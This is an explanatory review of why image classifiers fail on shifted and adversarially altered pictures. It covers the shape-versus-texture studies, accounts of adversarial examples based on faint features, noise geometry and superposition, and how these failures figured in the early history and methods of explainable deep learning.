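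Repainting images encourages a network to use shape, but it also exposes the network to much more varied pictures, so the experiment does not establish that using shape makes networks robust. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) cites later work suggesting that stylised training may help even without a stronger preference for shape.

### Removing one cue at a time

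Burgert and colleagues also doubt that the networks were biased towards texture. Repainting the images carried over colours and small shapes along with the texture. The new texture covered the background as well as the object, so the images contained more evidence for texture than for shape. People answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines of objects, which may have nudged them towards shape. Putting two cues in conflict shows which one a network follows, but not how much it relies on either in an ordinary photograph.

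They therefore removed one cue at a time from 800 photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6-by-6 grid also broke up smaller shapes. They smoothed away texture with a filter that kept most edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to grey. Twenty people took the same test.

The table gives accuracy after each change as a percentage of accuracy on the original pictures.

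| | Shuffled, 3 by 3 | Shuffled, 6 by 6 | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 lost almost three quarters of its accuracy when pictures were cut into a 6-by-6 grid and the pieces shuffled, even though shuffling leaves texture intact. It lost only about a fifth when the texture was smoothed away. Burgert's group conclude that the network relied mainly on small shapes, such as an eye or a wheel, rather than texture.

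The test has weaknesses. Shuffling creates sharp edges between the pieces, which could confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape. Smoothing reduces texture without removing it. Some modern training methods cut up or cover parts of images, which may have prepared networks trained this way for the shuffled images.

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. The 2018 study counted a picture full of bottles as a "bottle texture", although such a picture is also a collection of small shapes. Both studies found that older networks depended more than people do on small-scale detail, and that changing the training could greatly reduce this difference. What networks rely on also depends on the task. In Burgert's tests, networks trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture.

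### Patterns too faint to see

Texture and background are cues that people can see. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that networks also use cues that people can't see, and that adversarial attacks work by changing them.

They define a feature as any calculation $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number. With two categories, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

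$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]>0.$$

It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker has made the worst change $\delta$ that the perturbation budget allows:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0.$$

Floppy ears are a robust feature of dogs because they still look floppy when each pixel changes slightly. A non-robust feature also helps predict the category, but it becomes unreliable under such small changes. In *Malevolent Machine Learning*, published in Communications of the ACM, Ilyas describes one as a very faint pattern that indicates the right category. Ordinary training does not distinguish between the two kinds, since both reduce the loss.

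The main experiment tested whether adversarial changes contain such patterns. The researchers trained a network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way. For each training picture, they chose one of the ten labels at random, altered the picture slightly so that the network gave that label, and relabelled the picture to match. For example, a picture of a dog altered so that the network answered "cat" was now labelled "cat". To a person, the new dataset looks like ordinary pictures with mostly wrong labels.

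A new network trained from scratch on this collection alone was right 63.3% of the time on normal pictures with the correct labels, compared with 10% for guessing. In the same experiment on a simplified version of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9%.

The pictures labelled "cat" showed dogs, ships, trucks and everything else in about equal numbers, so the visible objects were almost no help in predicting the label, and the new network had to learn from the faint changes. If these had been meaningless quirks of the first network, the new one would have learned to detect patterns that normal photographs don't contain, and its accuracy would have stayed near 10%. Since it recognised real cats, the changes must have contained patterns that real cat pictures also contain.

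The attack may also have added faint traces of things people can see, such as a hint of whiskers. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) found that such traces could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy. Ilyas's group also ran a harder version of the experiment, which helps to answer this objection. They chose each new label according to the old one, so that, for example, every dog was labelled "cat". The visible object predicted the label perfectly in training, but a network that relied on it would get every normal test picture wrong. The new network still classified 43.7% of the normal CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly.

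The researchers also tried to remove the faint patterns by rebuilding each training picture so that it contained mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. A new network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way was much harder to fool than one trained on the originals. This suggests that the vulnerability comes partly from the data.

The account also explains why an image altered to fool one network often fools others. If networks trained on the same kind of pictures learn the same faint patterns, an attacker who changes those patterns will affect all the networks. Ilyas's group trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures and found that the designs that learned most from these pictures were also the easiest to fool with images made for another network.

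### Adversarial examples without a useful pattern

Not every adversarial example contains such a pattern. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) designed an attack to avoid these patterns. It alters a picture so that one network gives a chosen wrong answer while ten similar networks still give the right one. If the alteration had contained a pattern that networks commonly use, some of the ten should have responded to it.

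The attack fooled its target 98.6% of the time, about as often as an ordinary attack with the same budget. But new networks gave the same wrong answer only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the ordinary attack.

Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment, moving every label one place along the list of categories. A new network trained on pictures from the ordinary attack got 23.7% of normal pictures right, while one trained on pictures from the new attack got only 2.5% right. The second network gave 75.9% of the normal pictures the label one place along, because it had learned to match the visible objects with the shifted labels and had learned nothing about real objects from the attack's changes.

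Nakkiran's second example had no faint patterns to learn. Nakkiran made 10,000 images that were almost entirely black or almost entirely white, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A rule based on average brightness would separate the two kinds even if an attacker changed every pixel by nearly half the range between black and white. But when a network was trained until it also fitted the wrong labels, changing the pixels by about half a percent of that range changed its answer on almost every test image. The network was robust when Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the data, before it had memorised the wrong labels.

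In a reply, Ilyas's group accepted these results and said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful patterns. They pointed out that Nakkiran's examples didn't transfer to other networks, which is what their account would predict. Ordinary attacks still matter more in practice because they are the ones that work against networks whose weights are secret.

### Useful patterns that may be artefacts

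A pattern that helps to predict the label on new photographs isn't random noise. Buckner argues that it may still be an artefact rather than a property of the objects themselves. An artefact is a regular pattern that comes from the way an instrument or a program processes its input.

A lens flare is a familiar example. It gives information about where the light is in a photograph, but its shape and colour depend heavily on the camera. People who know about lens flares don't mistake them for objects in the scene. Buckner also describes a forest in Germany where sunlight flickering through the trees reliably brought on a visual migraine. The jagged shape that spread across Buckner's field of vision was a perfect sign of being in that forest on a sunny day, but it was not part of the forest.

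A network might also detect real patterns that people can't see, just as some birds with an extra kind of colour receptor can see contrasts in feathers that look uniformly dark to most people.

Buckner connects this to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald found so far fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green", so we can't choose between the two rules from past observations alone. People find "green" the natural choice, possibly because evolution shaped their sense of which things are alike. A network has no such history, and may learn a rule that fits the same images but seems bizarre to people.

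A strange mistake therefore doesn't prove that a network has learned nothing real. Buckner suggests separating artefacts from real patterns by working out which network designs produce which patterns, and by checking whether very different methods find the same ones. In some sciences, researchers could also test whether changing the pattern changes anything else in the world. The relabelling experiment can't tell the two apart, because an artefact that many networks share would also help a new network classify normal pictures.

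### Linear parts and errors in noise

Useful patterns explain what an attacker changes, but not why such a small change is enough. Buckner recounts that researchers first suspected the networks' nonlinear parts. Goodfellow's group argued instead that networks are too close to linear, so many tiny changes add up. The success of one-step attacks supports this. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli object in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) that attacks with many steps work better, which suggests that curvature matters too. Adversarial training also makes networks with the same nearly linear parts much harder to fool, so those parts alone can't explain the fragility.

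Among the other accounts that Salvatore and colleagues review is one from Nic Ford and colleagues, who argued in 2019 that adversarial examples follow from the ordinary mistakes that networks make on noisy images. Simple geometry shows why this is plausible. Suppose that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat near some photograph and lies at a distance $d$ from it. If random noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in each pixel value, it carries the picture across the boundary with probability

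$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the network is wrong on 1% of the noisy copies, $d$ is about $2.3\sigma$. A typical noisy copy of a picture with 150,528 pixel values is $\sqrt{150{,}528}\,\sigma$, or about $388\sigma$, from the original. The nearest mistake is therefore some 167 times closer than the noisy copies are. If the noise is a visible grain of 25 brightness steps, an attacker could reach that mistake with an average change of about 0.15 of a step per pixel value.

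By this reasoning, any network that even occasionally misclassifies images with visible noise should also misclassify some images whose changes are too small to see. Real decision boundaries are not perfectly flat, so the numbers are only rough estimates. The argument also does not explain why the network misclassifies noisy images.

### Superposition

Another explanation concerns how the network represents features internally. Researchers often describe a layer's output as a list of numbers in which each feature, such as fur or a wheel, corresponds to a direction. A list of $n$ numbers allows only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but a network can represent more than $n$ features if their directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. This works well when few features are present at once, because the interference between them is small.

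An attacker can make the interference large by slightly increasing many features at once. Suppose 1,000 other features each overlap with "fur" by 0.02. Increasing one of them by 0.05 adds only 0.001 to the signal for fur, but increasing all of them by that much adds 1. An attacker can repeat this in every layer.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) introduced this idea in tiny artificial networks but made no firm claim about how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) studied small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. When they made the features rarer, the networks used more superposition and generally became easier to attack. When they used adversarial training instead, superposition fell.

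They could test only half of this on a real network, because nobody can directly control superposition in one. They found that a standard tool for separating overlapping features worked better on adversarially trained versions of ResNet-18. This suggests that those versions had less superposition, although the tool measures it only indirectly. Even among the small networks, the adversarially trained ones were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so the amount of overlap does not fully explain robustness.

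Superposition is compatible with the useful patterns that Ilyas's group found. Gorton and Lewis suggest that an attack slightly activates many real features, and that together these look like noise to a person but a new network can still learn something from them.

### Exponential misalignment

Salvatore's group asked how many different images a network would confidently call a cat. They defined a network's perceptual manifold for a category as the set of all images the network assigns to that category with more than 90% confidence. They couldn't list every such image, so they estimated the number of independent directions in which the set extends.

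They start from random static and adjust it until the network is confident that it shows a cat. After doing this many times, they measure how the resulting images differ. If $\lambda_j$ is the amount of variation along direction $j$, the participation ratio is

$$d=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}.$$

If the images vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, $d$ is 10. If nearly all the variation is in one direction, $d$ is close to 1.

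A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values. The participation ratio was about 10 for real pictures of one category and about 3,060 for the images that an ordinary network confidently put in that category. On ImageNet, it was about 20 for real pictures and more than 130,000, out of a possible 150,528, for the images that ResNet-50 confidently put in one category. The researchers call this gap "exponential misalignment" because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of directions in which they can vary. With ten distinguishable steps in each direction, 10 directions allow $10^{10}$ images and 3,060 allow $10^{3060}$.

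If the images a network confidently labels "cat" extend in almost every direction, a picture of a dog can't be far from one of them. In a test of this idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the more robust networks had lower participation ratios (roughly, the number of directions in which such images extend), and random images were further from their confident regions. The most robust still had a ratio of about 250. People could recognise a few of the images that these networks confidently labelled as horses, dogs or deer, while those from ordinary networks looked like static.

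The correlation is clear, but it doesn't show that the number of directions causes the fragility. Part of the correlation may come from the method. Random static varies in every direction, so if a small adjustment makes a network confident, the adjusted images will still vary in almost every direction. A network that is easy to fool near static would then have a high participation ratio for that reason alone.

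### One cause or two?

Both failures are possible because training rewards average accuracy on images from one source, but they seem to have partly different causes. Grass behind a cow is a shortcut that fails when the scenery changes. Adversarial training does little to penalize this shortcut, because no invisible change can remove a field of grass. A faint pattern could be present in cow pictures from every country and camera, so training on more varied photographs would not penalize a network for using it.

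CLIP provides the clearest evidence that a network can improve on one of these failures and still have another. It lost much less accuracy than older networks on unfamiliar kinds of images, and in Burgert's test it used shape, texture and colour more like people do than any other network tested. Yet Salvatore's group found that CLIP's confident regions filled nearly all of the space of possible images. The participation ratio was above 135,000 for "a photo of a bedroom", and about the same for a string of random letters. An attacker could also reduce the accuracy of a multimodal model with an ordinary CLIP encoder to 0% on questions about photographs. These studies did not all test the same version of CLIP, so testing a single network for all of these failures would provide stronger evidence.

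Adversarial training did not make a CIFAR-10 network more robust to Recht's new photographs, and it made other networks perform worse on images with artificial fog. Communications of the ACM reports that Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen's team found adversarially trained networks seemed more prone to giving completely different images the same label.

Failures on shifted and adversarial images overlap. Adversarial training helps on average with artificially damaged images, though not with fog, and mistakes on grainy images are geometrically related to mistakes on invisibly altered ones. But Nakkiran's example of black and white squares shows that memorising some wrong labels can make a network extremely easy to attack, even with no change of domain and no shortcut in the images.

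## Did these failures motivate explainable deep learning?

These failures only partly motivated explainable deep learning. When Christian Szegedy's group described adversarial examples in December 2013, other researchers were already making pictures of what deep networks respond to, because nobody understood why the networks worked so well. From 2017, several papers on explanation cited adversarial examples as a reason for the work. The US military started its programme on explainable AI for a different reason. People could not see how a system reached its answers, so they could not tell when to trust it. Shortcuts seem to have influenced the field more than adversarial examples did.

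### Three papers in late 2013

AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest by almost ten percentage points. A year later, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wrote in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* that there was still "no clear understanding of why they perform so well", and that without this understanding, researchers could only design better networks by trial and error.

Their method runs a trained network backwards. They pick one internal signal, set the others in its layer to zero and trace the signal back through the earlier layers to the pixels. This produces a picture of the pattern that triggered the signal. Signals in the early layers responded to edges and colours, and signals in later layers to things like dogs' faces and keyboards. One signal in the fifth layer responded to the grass behind the objects.

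The pictures also helped improve AlexNet. Its first layer picked up very fine and very coarse detail but little in between, and its second layer contained artefacts because the first layer's filters moved across the image in steps that were too large. Zeiler and Fergus cut the filters' width from 11 pixels to 7 and the step from 4 to 2, and the network became more accurate.

Zeiler and Fergus also wanted to know whether the network recognised an object or just its surroundings. They slid a grey square across a picture and recorded the probability of the correct label at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply and the network predicted "tennis ball" instead, because the dog had a ball. They concluded that the network was locating objects, although they illustrated this with only three pictures. Researchers were therefore already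 worried about what would later be called shortcuts.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, followed in December. They also wanted to understand what a network had learned about the appearance of objects. They introduced the saliency map for deep image classifiers, an early form of attribution map, which is a picture that scores each pixel by its supposed importance to the output. Near a particular picture $I_0$, they approximate the network's score $S_c$ for a category $c$ by a weighted sum of pixel values:

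$$S_c(I)\approx w^{T}I+b,\qquad w=\left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

The map shows the size of $w$ at each pixel, using the largest of the three colour values. Changing a bright pixel slightly would alter the score a lot.

The fast gradient sign method, published a year later, uses nearly the same calculation. The saliency map uses only the size of each number in the gradient, while the attack uses only the sign. Simonyan's group noted that the bright pixels "need to be changed the least to affect the class score the most", but never mentioned adversarial examples. They expected these pixels to show where the object was, and used the maps to enter ImageNet's 2013 contest for locating objects. The winner's error rate was 29.9%. Theirs was 46.4%, which was respectable for a network that had never been trained on object locations.

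The idea was even older. Simonyan and colleagues credit a similar technique to Baehrens and colleagues, who published *How to explain individual classification decisions* in 2010.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported adversarial examples in the same month, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Rob Fergus, who co-wrote the November paper, also co-wrote this one. The first half of the paper is about interpretation. Earlier researchers had tried to work out what a single unit in a network represented by collecting the pictures that activated it most. If those pictures all showed a digit with a round lower stroke, for example, they concluded that the unit detected such strokes. Szegedy's group did the same for random combinations of units and found that the pictures had just as much in common. A shared theme is therefore weak evidence that an individual unit has its own meaning.

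"Intriguing properties of neural networks" described the networks' solutions as "uninterpretable", but it did not propose explanation as the remedy for adversarial examples. It tested training on those examples instead, a year before Goodfellow's group did so with a faster attack. A small network trained on a changing pool of altered digits misclassified fewer than 1.2% of ordinary test digits, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size trained with a standard technique against overfitting.

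### Papers that did cite adversarial examples

By early 2017, interpretability was already a large subject. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, found more than 20,000 related publications on Google Scholar from the previous five years. Several papers from the next two years gave brittleness as a reason to study interpretability.

Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) begin their survey, *Explaining Explanations*, with a program for scoring defendants' risk of reoffending, which an investigation had found to be racially biased. They then describe how image networks confidently label meaningless patterns, and how invisible changes to an image can flip a network's answer. The potential for such behaviour, they write, "highlights the need for explanations", and they give discrimination and brittleness equal weight.

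Qi, Khorram and Li (2017) present trust as the main problem in *Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations*. A doctor told by a network that a scan shows cancer, or a pilot told to land at once, will want a reason for that answer, however accurate the network is on benchmarks. They add that "the lack of trust is worsened" by adversarial examples. This version of the paper dates from November 2017 or later, since it cites a preprint from that month.

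Their method condenses a network's internal signals into a few concepts, such as the golden feathers and red forehead of a European goldfinch. They measured how closely these concepts reproduced the network's output, how distinct the concepts were from one another, and how well each was confined to one part of the image. None of these measures tests whether the explanations help with adversarial examples.

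Stock and Cisse (2017) ran such a test in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*. They wrote that adversarial examples and learned biases "question the reliability of these methods", and studied whether explanations would help the people who use a network. They altered pictures from 20 ImageNet categories, which cut a ResNet-101's accuracy from 77.31% to 7.96%. Then they showed each altered picture to five online workers and asked whether the network's new answer was relevant to it. In other trials, workers saw an explanation instead of the whole picture. The explanation showed only the eight parts that most supported the network's answer, according to LIME, a program that estimates each part's importance by hiding different parts of the picture.

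At least four of the five workers accepted the network's new answer for 22.01% of the pictures that fooled it when they saw the whole picture, and for 30.80% when they saw the explanation. Stock and Cisse describe this as reducing the impact of the attack. That description fits some cases, such as an altered picture of a jeep that the network labelled "ambulance", where the explanation highlighted a red cross that really was in the picture. In other cases, they admit, the cropped parts were ambiguous enough to make a wrong label seem plausible. An explanation that makes a wrong answer more convincing hurts users who need to catch the network's mistakes.

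*Analysis of Explainers of Black Box Deep Neural Networks for Computer Vision* (Buhrmester, Münch and Arens, 2019), a survey of explanation methods, best fits the claim that these failures motivated the field. Its opening pages describe invisible perturbations, stickers on road signs, the cat with elephant skin and a dog-or-wolf classifier that relied on snow. Before discussing ethics and law, Buhrmester and colleagues conclude that relying on a network that seems to perform well can be harmful if nobody can see how it works.

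These papers appeared four to six years after the first saliency maps for deep image classifiers. Adversarial examples did not start the field of explainable deep learning, but they gave it a new argument and perhaps attracted some new researchers.

### The DARPA programme

David Gunning managed the Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) programme at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. On 11 August 2016 he presented the programme's plans to researchers who might apply for funding. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2016) described machine-learning models as "opaque, non-intuitive, and difficult for people to understand". One slide listed questions a user might want to ask an AI system, including "Why did you do that?", "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?"

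The 32 slides and their notes don't mention adversarial examples or differences between the data a system is trained on and the data it is used on, though a person worried about brittleness would also ask when a system fails. Gunning's examples of impressive AI were Watson, which plays a quiz show, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go.

The programme was for people who use AI systems in their work, such as an analyst searching video for suspicious activity or an operator sending autonomous vehicles on missions. Gunning proposed to measure whether explanations satisfied these users, helped them predict what the system would do, improved their work and led them to trust the system only when they should. Identifying and correcting the system's errors counted as "extra credit". He expected to fund roughly 8 to 12 teams to build explainable systems, at about $800,000 to $2 million a year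 each.

The four-year programme began in May 2017 with 11 such teams and another that studied the psychology of explanation. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, the later official account by Gunning and Aha, mentions brittleness only in passing. They note that the algorithms analysts use produce false alarms and are prone to "concept drift", a change over time in the patterns an algorithm has learned. They also say that users should explore a system's unusual cases, including ways to fool a deep network. One team, at Oregon State University, built on the explanation method of Qi and Li, so at least one team used work that cited adversarial examples.

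### Four reasons and a pneumonia model

Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give four reasons for explaining AI systems:

- Verification: experts should be able to check a system before anyone relies on it, especially in medicine.
- Improvement: engineers can fix a system more easily if they understand its weaknesses, and can choose between two systems that are equally accurate but use different features.
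- Learning from the system: AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with a move that no expert expected, and a scientist might discover a law of nature in the same way.
- Legal compliance: a person whom a bank's software has turned down for a loan may have a right to know why.

Brittleness is mainly relevant to verification and improvement. Samek and colleagues illustrated verification with a program that estimated a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia, a case first reported by Rich Caruana and colleagues in 2015. The program did not classify images. It had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than others, which was true in the data because hospitals watched and treated those patients more closely.

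A hypothetical example shows why a test would miss the problem. Suppose that 10% of ordinary pneumonia patients die. Patients who also have asthma get intensive care, and 5% of them die, but 20% would die without it. A program trained on the hospital's records will rate the asthma patients as safer, and more records from the same hospital will confirm this. If doctors then use the ratings to decide who gets intensive care, the death rate among asthma patients could rise from 5% to 20%.

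This resembles a failure on shifted images, but it isn't domain shift in the strict sense, because the same kinds of patients come to the hospital and the correct prediction for a patient with asthma changes when the treatment does. A more robust program would have made the same mistake. A doctor who saw the rule would reject it at once, so the case is a strong argument for explanation, but the argument doesn't depend on vision networks being brittle.

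Two of the three researchers later treated the problems separately. In *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Samek and Müller (2019) list adversarial attacks and the lack of explanations as different obstacles to the use of AI, and say they will address only the second. Their first reason for addressing it is Clever Hans behaviour, in which a model achieves high test accuracy through a shortcut. The name comes from a horse that seemed to do sums around 1900 but was reading the questioner's reactions. Their examples include networks that recognise boats by the water and horses by a photographer's watermark. They write that such networks will "certainly fail" in the real world. Failures on unfamiliar images were therefore central to their case for explanations, and they treated adversarial examples as a related but separate problem.

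The field as a whole had broader aims. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey that covers much more than vision, found that the most common reason for seeking explainability in the papers it reviewed was to extract information about a model's inner relations.

### Accuracy as an incomplete goal

A test score does not show whether a network is brittle or unfair. Lipton (2016) argues in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that people demand interpretability when test accuracy does not capture everything they care about in practice. For example, an employer who uses software to choose staff wants productive employees, but also wants the choices to be legal and ethical, and it is hard to express legality and ethics as a number for a program to maximise.

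Lipton sorts the aims he found in the literature into five groups: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness and fairness. He puts both kinds of brittleness under transferability, the ability to cope with new conditions. He also includes the asthma case there, and he calls adversarial examples "mistakes a human wouldn't make". So by 2016 a leading critic of the field had named these failures as a reason for interpretability, within one of the five aims.

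He also questions what people mean by trust. If it means only confidence that a model is accurate, then a sufficiently accurate model deserves trust and needs no explanation. But people may also care about which cases it gets wrong. They lose nothing by handing a decision over to a model that fails only where people fail too, but a human supervisor is still useful if the model fails on cases that people find easy.

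Doshi-Velez and Kim trace the need for explanation to what they call incompleteness, meaning that nobody has fully specified what the system should do. They distinguish this from ordinary uncertainty, such as not knowing a missile's exact position. An engineer can calculate the likely size of that error, but nobody can make such a calculation for a danger missing from the specification. Safety is one of their examples, because a complex system is "almost never completely testable".

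They do not think that every system needs explaining. Mistakes by a program that picks advertisements do little harm, and people trust aircraft collision-avoidance systems because engineers have studied them thoroughly and tested them in real use.

Later statements of aims are similarly mixed. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes interpretability as crucial for high-stakes decisions and for troubleshooting, but none of the ten research challenges it lists is about adversarial examples. Gu (2022), in *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models*, attributes both opacity and adversarial vulnerability to networks recognising objects by different visual features from those people use. This difference makes the networks' answers hard to interpret and gives attackers something to exploit. By 2025, interpretability research was also influencing work on adversarial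 examples. Gorton and Lewis used superposition, an idea from that research, to explain why adversarial examples exist.

### From "brittle" to "must be explained"

Whatever first motivated the field, brittleness might still be a good reason for it. The argument needs several steps:

1. A high test score shows only that a network does well on images from the same source as the test.
2. A network can get that score by relying on cues that fail elsewhere.
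3. In use, the network will meet images on which those cues fail, and some of its mistakes will do serious harm.
4. Nobody can test all such images in advance.
5. An explanation shows people which cues the network relies on, and people can tell which of them will fail.
6. No other method does this as well.

It follows that people should not rely on the network until someone has explained it.

The drop in accuracy on ObjectNet and the X-ray network that learned to recognise hospitals are strong evidence that a test score can mislead. Whether the mistakes do serious harm depends on how the network is used. Samek and Müller give the example of a phone camera that fails to recognise someone, which does little harm.

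Nobody can test a vision network on every possible image. An image with 150,528 pixel values, each with 256 possible levels, can take $256^{150{,}528}$ forms, a number with more than 362,000 digits. People reasonably trust collision-avoidance systems after long experience, even though nobody has tested those in every possible situation either. Incomplete testing is a reason for caution, and explaining a network's decisions is one of several ways to be cautious.

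The argument depends mostly on the claim that people can spot a bad cue once they see it. For that to be true, the explanation must be correct and people must know which cues are sound. They often do know when the cue is a shortcut. For example, a doctor knows that asthma is dangerous, and anyone can tell that a watermark is not part of a horse.

Adversarial examples are much harder. Ilyas's group described faint but useful patterns that networks use. A person who learns that a network uses one of them has no obvious way to judge whether the pattern is sound. An attribution map might mark the right pixels without showing what is wrong with them.

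Understanding a system also doesn't make it hard to fool. The simple program that Goodfellow's group trained to tell threes from sevens had one weight for each pixel, and anyone could have read them all, but it still failed on almost all the altered digits. Lipton gives the example of FICO, which calculates credit scores with a fairly simple statistical model that it chose partly because people can interpret it. Borrowers who know how the model works can more easily manipulate it by asking for higher credit limits and spending the same as before, which raises their scores without making them better able to repay a loan.

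Shortcuts are therefore a much better argument for explainable deep learning than adversarial examples are. An explanation might still help engineers find and remove whatever an attacker exploits, but they would have to do further work on the network.

### Better tests, more varied data and proofs

Most of the progress described in earlier sections came from responses to brittleness other than explaining networks. The test sets ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet exposed large losses of accuracy without anyone having to explain a network. Engineers can also use test scores to check whether a repair has worked. But somebody has to think of the relevant difference between images before they can test for it, and a hospital that has only its own X-rays cannot measure how well its software would work on another hospital's.

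More varied training data can remove a shortcut that no one has noticed. If the cows in a training set stand on sand as often as on grass, the background no longer helps a network recognize them. But CLIP networks lost much of their advantage on image styles missing from their training set, so this remedy works best for the kinds of variation that the training data includes.

A formal guarantee, such as the robustness proofs for a few networks on RobustBench, requires an exact definition of the allowed changes. This definition is easy to write for a perturbation budget of 8/255, but nobody knows how to write one for "an X-ray from a different hospital". In *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) also report that proof methods could handle only small networks or gave only approximate answers.

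Huang and colleagues suggest how these approaches could fit together. In the car and aircraft industries, they write, a manufacturer must show that a product is safe before selling it, and investigators must be able to explain any unexpected behaviour afterwards. They apply the same division to deep networks. Certification uses tests and proofs to check that a network resists small perturbations, while explanation accounts for what the network did. On this view, adversarial examples are mainly a reason for better certification.

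Explanations were supposed to help engineers find faults that nobody had thought to look for, which the other approaches could not do. For example, it is easy to design a test for whether a network relies on watermarks, but only for someone who already suspects that it does. Engineers could also use an explanation to work out what to change, whereas a low score shows only that something is wrong.

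Samek and Müller go further and say that, in extreme cases, an explanation can reveal a network's misbehaviour from a single test image, while the usual evaluation methods need large test sets. That would be an advantage, but one image can show only that the network used a bad cue once. Engineers still need many images to find out how often the network uses the cue and how much its accuracy depends on it.

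## How can an explanation expose a shortcut that a test score hides?

An explanation can show which part of a picture a network's answer depended on, even when the answer is right. If that part is a watermark or a patch of snow, a person can see that the network was right for a bad reason, then change that part and check whether the answer changes. A test score cannot reveal this because all right answers count the same, however the network reached them.

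Clever Hans behaviour is named after a horse that tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof. In 1904, a commission that included a zoo director and several schoolteachers found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether Hans could see the person asking. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right (89%) when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 (6%) when he could not. He was responding to small changes in posture that people unintentionally made as his taps approached the right number. More sums with the questioner in view would only have confirmed his high score. Pfungst had to think of the cue before he could remove it, but a good explanation method would identify the cue without requiring people to guess it first.

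### The input gradient and layer-wise relevance propagation

The simplest method uses the gradient, as Simonyan's group did for their saliency maps. The gradient shows which pixels, if changed slightly, would most alter the network's score for a label. Those are not always the pixels that produced the score. Samek and colleagues describe a picture where yellow flowers hide part of a rooster. The gradient can be large on the flowers because replacing them with more rooster would raise the rooster score, even though flowers are not evidence of a rooster.

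Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides up the score itself. It starts from the network's output and works back one layer at a time until every pixel has a share, which researchers call its relevance. Each neuron, a unit that adds up weighted inputs, passes its relevance back in proportion to what each input contributed:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}}\,R_j.$$

Here $x_i$ is the value of input $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight that neuron $j$ gives it, $R_j$ is the relevance of neuron $j$, and $R_i$ is the relevance that input $i$ receives. The fractions for each neuron add up to 1, so the total relevance is preserved and the pixel scores add up to the output. Programs usually add a small number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which makes this equality approximate.

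Suppose a neuron calculates a score for "horse" from three inputs, which measure how strongly earlier layers detected a mane, a watermark and water.

| Input | Value | Weight | Value × weight | Size of gradient | LRP relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mane | 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Watermark | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Water | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The output is 6 + 5 − 1 = 10. The mane's share of this is 6/10, the watermark's is 5/10 and the water's is −1/10, so their relevance scores are 6, 5 and −1, which add up to the output. The negative score means that the water counted against "horse".

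The gradient ranks the watermark first because a small increase in the watermark signal would raise the score more than the same increase in the mane signal. LRP ranks the mane first because it contributed most to this picture's score. Without a watermark, the watermark signal and its relevance would both be 0, but its gradient would still be 5.

In a deeper network, the neuron might receive a relevance of only 4 from the layer above. It would pass back 2.4, 2 and −0.4, which add up to 4.

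A common alternative rule divides the same total relevance of 10 among the positive contributions only. It gives the mane about 5.5, the watermark about 4.5 and the water nothing. An LRP heatmap therefore depends on the researcher's choice of rule as well as on the network.

### LIME's simple stand-in model

The gradient and LRP require access to a network's internal numbers. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which only needs to run the model and record its outputs.

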